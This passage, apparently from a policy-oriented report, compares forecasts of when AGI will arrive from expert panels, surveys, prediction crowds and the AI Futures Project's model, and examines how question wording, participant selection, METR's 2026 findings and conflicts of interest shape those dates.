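Karger defended asking people to forecast the panel's verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, which would make a direct question impossible to score. Karger also argued that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable, but points out that two people could both predict a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict for unrelated reasons. One may think rapid progress is as likely as not, while the other thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal suggests asking people for their own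 probabilities as well as their forecasts of the panel. The 2026 question about AGI asks for a probability instead of a percentage of panelists, but it didn't adopt the rest of this advice.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slowest one, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. The Metaculus crowd didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, though the conditions for that forecast were more detailed. Panelists who expected less progress than in the slowest scenario had no option that fitted their view, and the middle scenario may have looked moderate only because it was between the other two.

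### How wording changes a survey's dates

Katja Grace's survey for AI Impacts in autumn 2023 drew responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Their combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2060.

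The survey asked other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This time the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be no later than the one for machines that can do every task. The survey told people to consider only whether such machines could be built, so slow adoption by businesses doesn't explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, brings to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" doesn't.

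Asking for years instead of probabilities also changes the result. In Grace's 2016 survey, some researchers were asked how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their median answer was 40. Others were asked for the probability of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. If the two groups held the same views and answered consistently, the second median would have been 50%. Grace's team asks half the respondents each version, fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, so the published date is a compromise between the two wordings.

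LEAP asked its panelists for a year. If they are like Grace's researchers, asking them for the probability of AGI by 2050 might have produced a figure below the 40% in the table, and a later date. Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts. The sizes of these effects suggest that many respondents have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. The 2023 date is also old for this field, and the researchers in the 2022 round expected shorter-run milestones much later than they happened.

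### One group of people and four milestones

Roughly the same group of XPT participants forecast several versions of advanced AI, so their answers show how much the definition matters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the median forecasts.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 45.5% |
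| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable effect, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The four tests were a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine, questions from many expert fields, interview-level programming problems, and learning a difficult Atari game from 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that a system would pass them all by 2060, and a 13% chance that AI could replace human labour by 2070. These forecasts can be consistent, since passing the tests is easier than doing every job. But a newspaper could truthfully report either that superforecasters expect advanced AI by 2060 or that they think AGI by 2070 is unlikely.

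Some of the answers are harder to reconcile. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The median superforecaster also gave 15% growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. These answers came from an unpaid survey after the tournament. During the tournament, participants worked in teams and could earn prizes, so differences in care and effort may partly explain the difference between the upper and lower rows of the table.

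Breaking the question into parts changed the answer too. Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train an AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts of some inputs, such as spending, into the model and got a 35% chance of such an AI by 2070. That is about nine times the 3.8% chance the superforecasters gave explosive growth, although the two milestones differ and the model keeps Cotra's other assumptions. The model's median date was about 2080 with the superforecasters' inputs, while Cotra's median was 2040.

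The figures for AI specialists come from very few people. Only nine gave a date for the four tests, and the 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 came from five. As the groups discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for the four tests shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from one another or just become less willing to disagree with the group.

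### A crowd that anyone can join

Metaculus questions stay open for years, and users can change their forecasts at any time. When XPT participants made their final forecasts on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus crowd's median was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The XPT's four tests were harder than the weak definition and easier than the strong one, so if only definitions mattered, the XPT's dates should have fallen between 2028 and 2040. Instead, the experts' date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, six and twenty years after the end of that range. The choice of participants, or the way they worked, must explain at least those gaps.

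Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to answer questions about it. Users can also see the crowd's current forecast, which makes their answers less independent. The median can move because people have changed their minds or because different people have answered, and a chart of the median doesn't show which. But the crowd can respond to news within days, and its forecast moves in both directions. Its predicted AGI date became later during 2025.

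Forecasters with good records also disagree. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of highly successful forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Three months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The definitions differ and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but anyone asking superforecasters for a number would get very different answers depending on which group they asked. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years but that none seemed especially reliable.

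### A forecast that moves in both directions

The AI Futures Project uses a small team and a mathematical model instead of a crowd. The model simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Team members choose their own inputs, then adjust the results for whatever they think the model leaves out. They publish their reasons whenever they change their dates. Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or for the nearest equivalent he was using, has changed considerably.

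| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress than expected on the MATH and MMLU tests |
| April 2025 | 2031 | New models of AI progress and better results on research tasks |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down |
| January 2026 | 2035 | A new model with slower early progress |
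| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete |

Forecasts moved later in 2025 for several reasons. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for a very fast year, in which AI might already have completed eight-hour software tasks half the time. Instead, he wrote, the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without a big jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, cited this reasoning when he moved his median to the end of 2029. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

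By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the faster trend, so both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought AI must handle before it could automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He gave his reason, but the requirement is mostly a judgment if he can cut it by two thirds because of one new model.

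METR's November report caused a much larger change. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than use the best human researchers without AI. A stronger forecast is that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

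The team checked the date for the AI researcher in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The team also ran the full model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure could mislead if the model was wrong because it lacks an important cause. In that case, the few that match may do so for the wrong reasons, and their later course would be weak evidence about the future. Lifland and colleagues list possible explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one.

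### Where critics dispute the November forecast

The team shows its steps, so critics can say which one they reject. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated but doubts that AI labour caused most of it. In a model by Greenblatt, if computing power for experiments grew to twice its usual trend, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. A company would have good reason to give its researchers more computing power if they had become more productive.

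Tadepalli also distrusts the staff's own estimates. In informal emoji polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached twelvefold in October. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to keep the newest AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the alternative for OpenAI's researchers was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI.

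The most important objection for the ministry is about the last step, from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do every office job. People who expect AGI late often think this step will take years, because AI will need data from fields where progress is harder to measure. METR's report contains no evidence on that point. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, and a 25% chance that it would then lead to full white-collar automation by the end of that year, should forecast a 15% chance of that automation, compared with the team's range of 35–65%.

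In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and thinks many people are only now responding to evidence they should have taken into account months ago. He also warns that people discussing timelines often mean different events, from the automation of AI research to the point at which humans lose control. Averaging their dates would therefore combine answers to different questions.

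### Why the panel and the modellers are so far apart

The timing of METR's report explains only a small part of the gap. In April 2026, before the report, Lifland's median was about mid-2033. The LEAP experts' answers from that month and the next imply an overall median of about 2057. The gap was already more than twenty years, even though Lifland's milestone requires more skill.

Different assumptions may explain more. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down, while LEAP's panelists must allow for laws, wars and anything else that might cause delay. If governments pause AI development in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues want them to, the panel's forecast will look better even though the modellers' forecast was never properly tested.

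People also joined these groups by different routes. The institute invites experts for their standing in a field. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts included 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. That mix may not matter much, since only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons between these groups in the first three surveys showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Selection by belief probably has a stronger effect. Few people who expect AGI in 2100 would spend their careers modelling its arrival, and in 2021 Lifland leaned towards later dates because he thought people who worked on AI safety were unusually likely to expect AGI soon.

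The modellers have also spent far longer on the question than the panelists. Lifland and Kokotajlo have worked on it for years, while a panelist may spend an hour on AGI in a month when they also answer several other questions. Long study should reduce careless mistakes, such as giving an event a lower chance by 2100 than by 2070, but it can also make people more attached to one way of seeing the problem.

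The panel and the modellers rely on some of the same evidence. LEAP's survey quoted METR's measurements of task length, and the AI Futures Project used them to calibrate its model. If METR's tests overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, both groups' forecasts could be too early, and any future agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

The case for the panel's median is that no single person's theory or interests can move it far, and one surprising report is unlikely to shift it by years. The panel does respond to events. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But a stable forecast can be consistently wrong, and Todd found that superforecasters had recently underestimated AI progress more than the experts had.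 The ministry also can't tell from a median date what assumptions produced it. The institute collects panelists' written reasons, but these come from hundreds of people who may have reached similar dates by incompatible arguments.

A modeller's forecast is easier to examine, because an official who doubts one assumption can change it and see a new date, and the team's short-run predictions provide an early check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. They graded their own work, and the choice of measures affects the result, but readers can check it. An open model can still be inaccurate, and within twelve months Lifland pushed his median date back by four years and then brought it forward by a year and a half.

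Both sides have interests that could influence their forecasts. Jonas Vollmer, who worked on *AI 2027*, is at a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten. The team campaigns to slow AI development, and an early date makes that case more urgent. It also kept the year in the title of its best-known work even after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. LEAP's panel includes employees of leading AI companies, whose shares may be worth more if investors expect AGI soon. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to dispute claims that AI will soon replace superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to how the institute had summarised a LEAP survey on when AI would beat superforecasters. The company may well be right about the survey, but its interest makes it a poor source for a neutral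 date.
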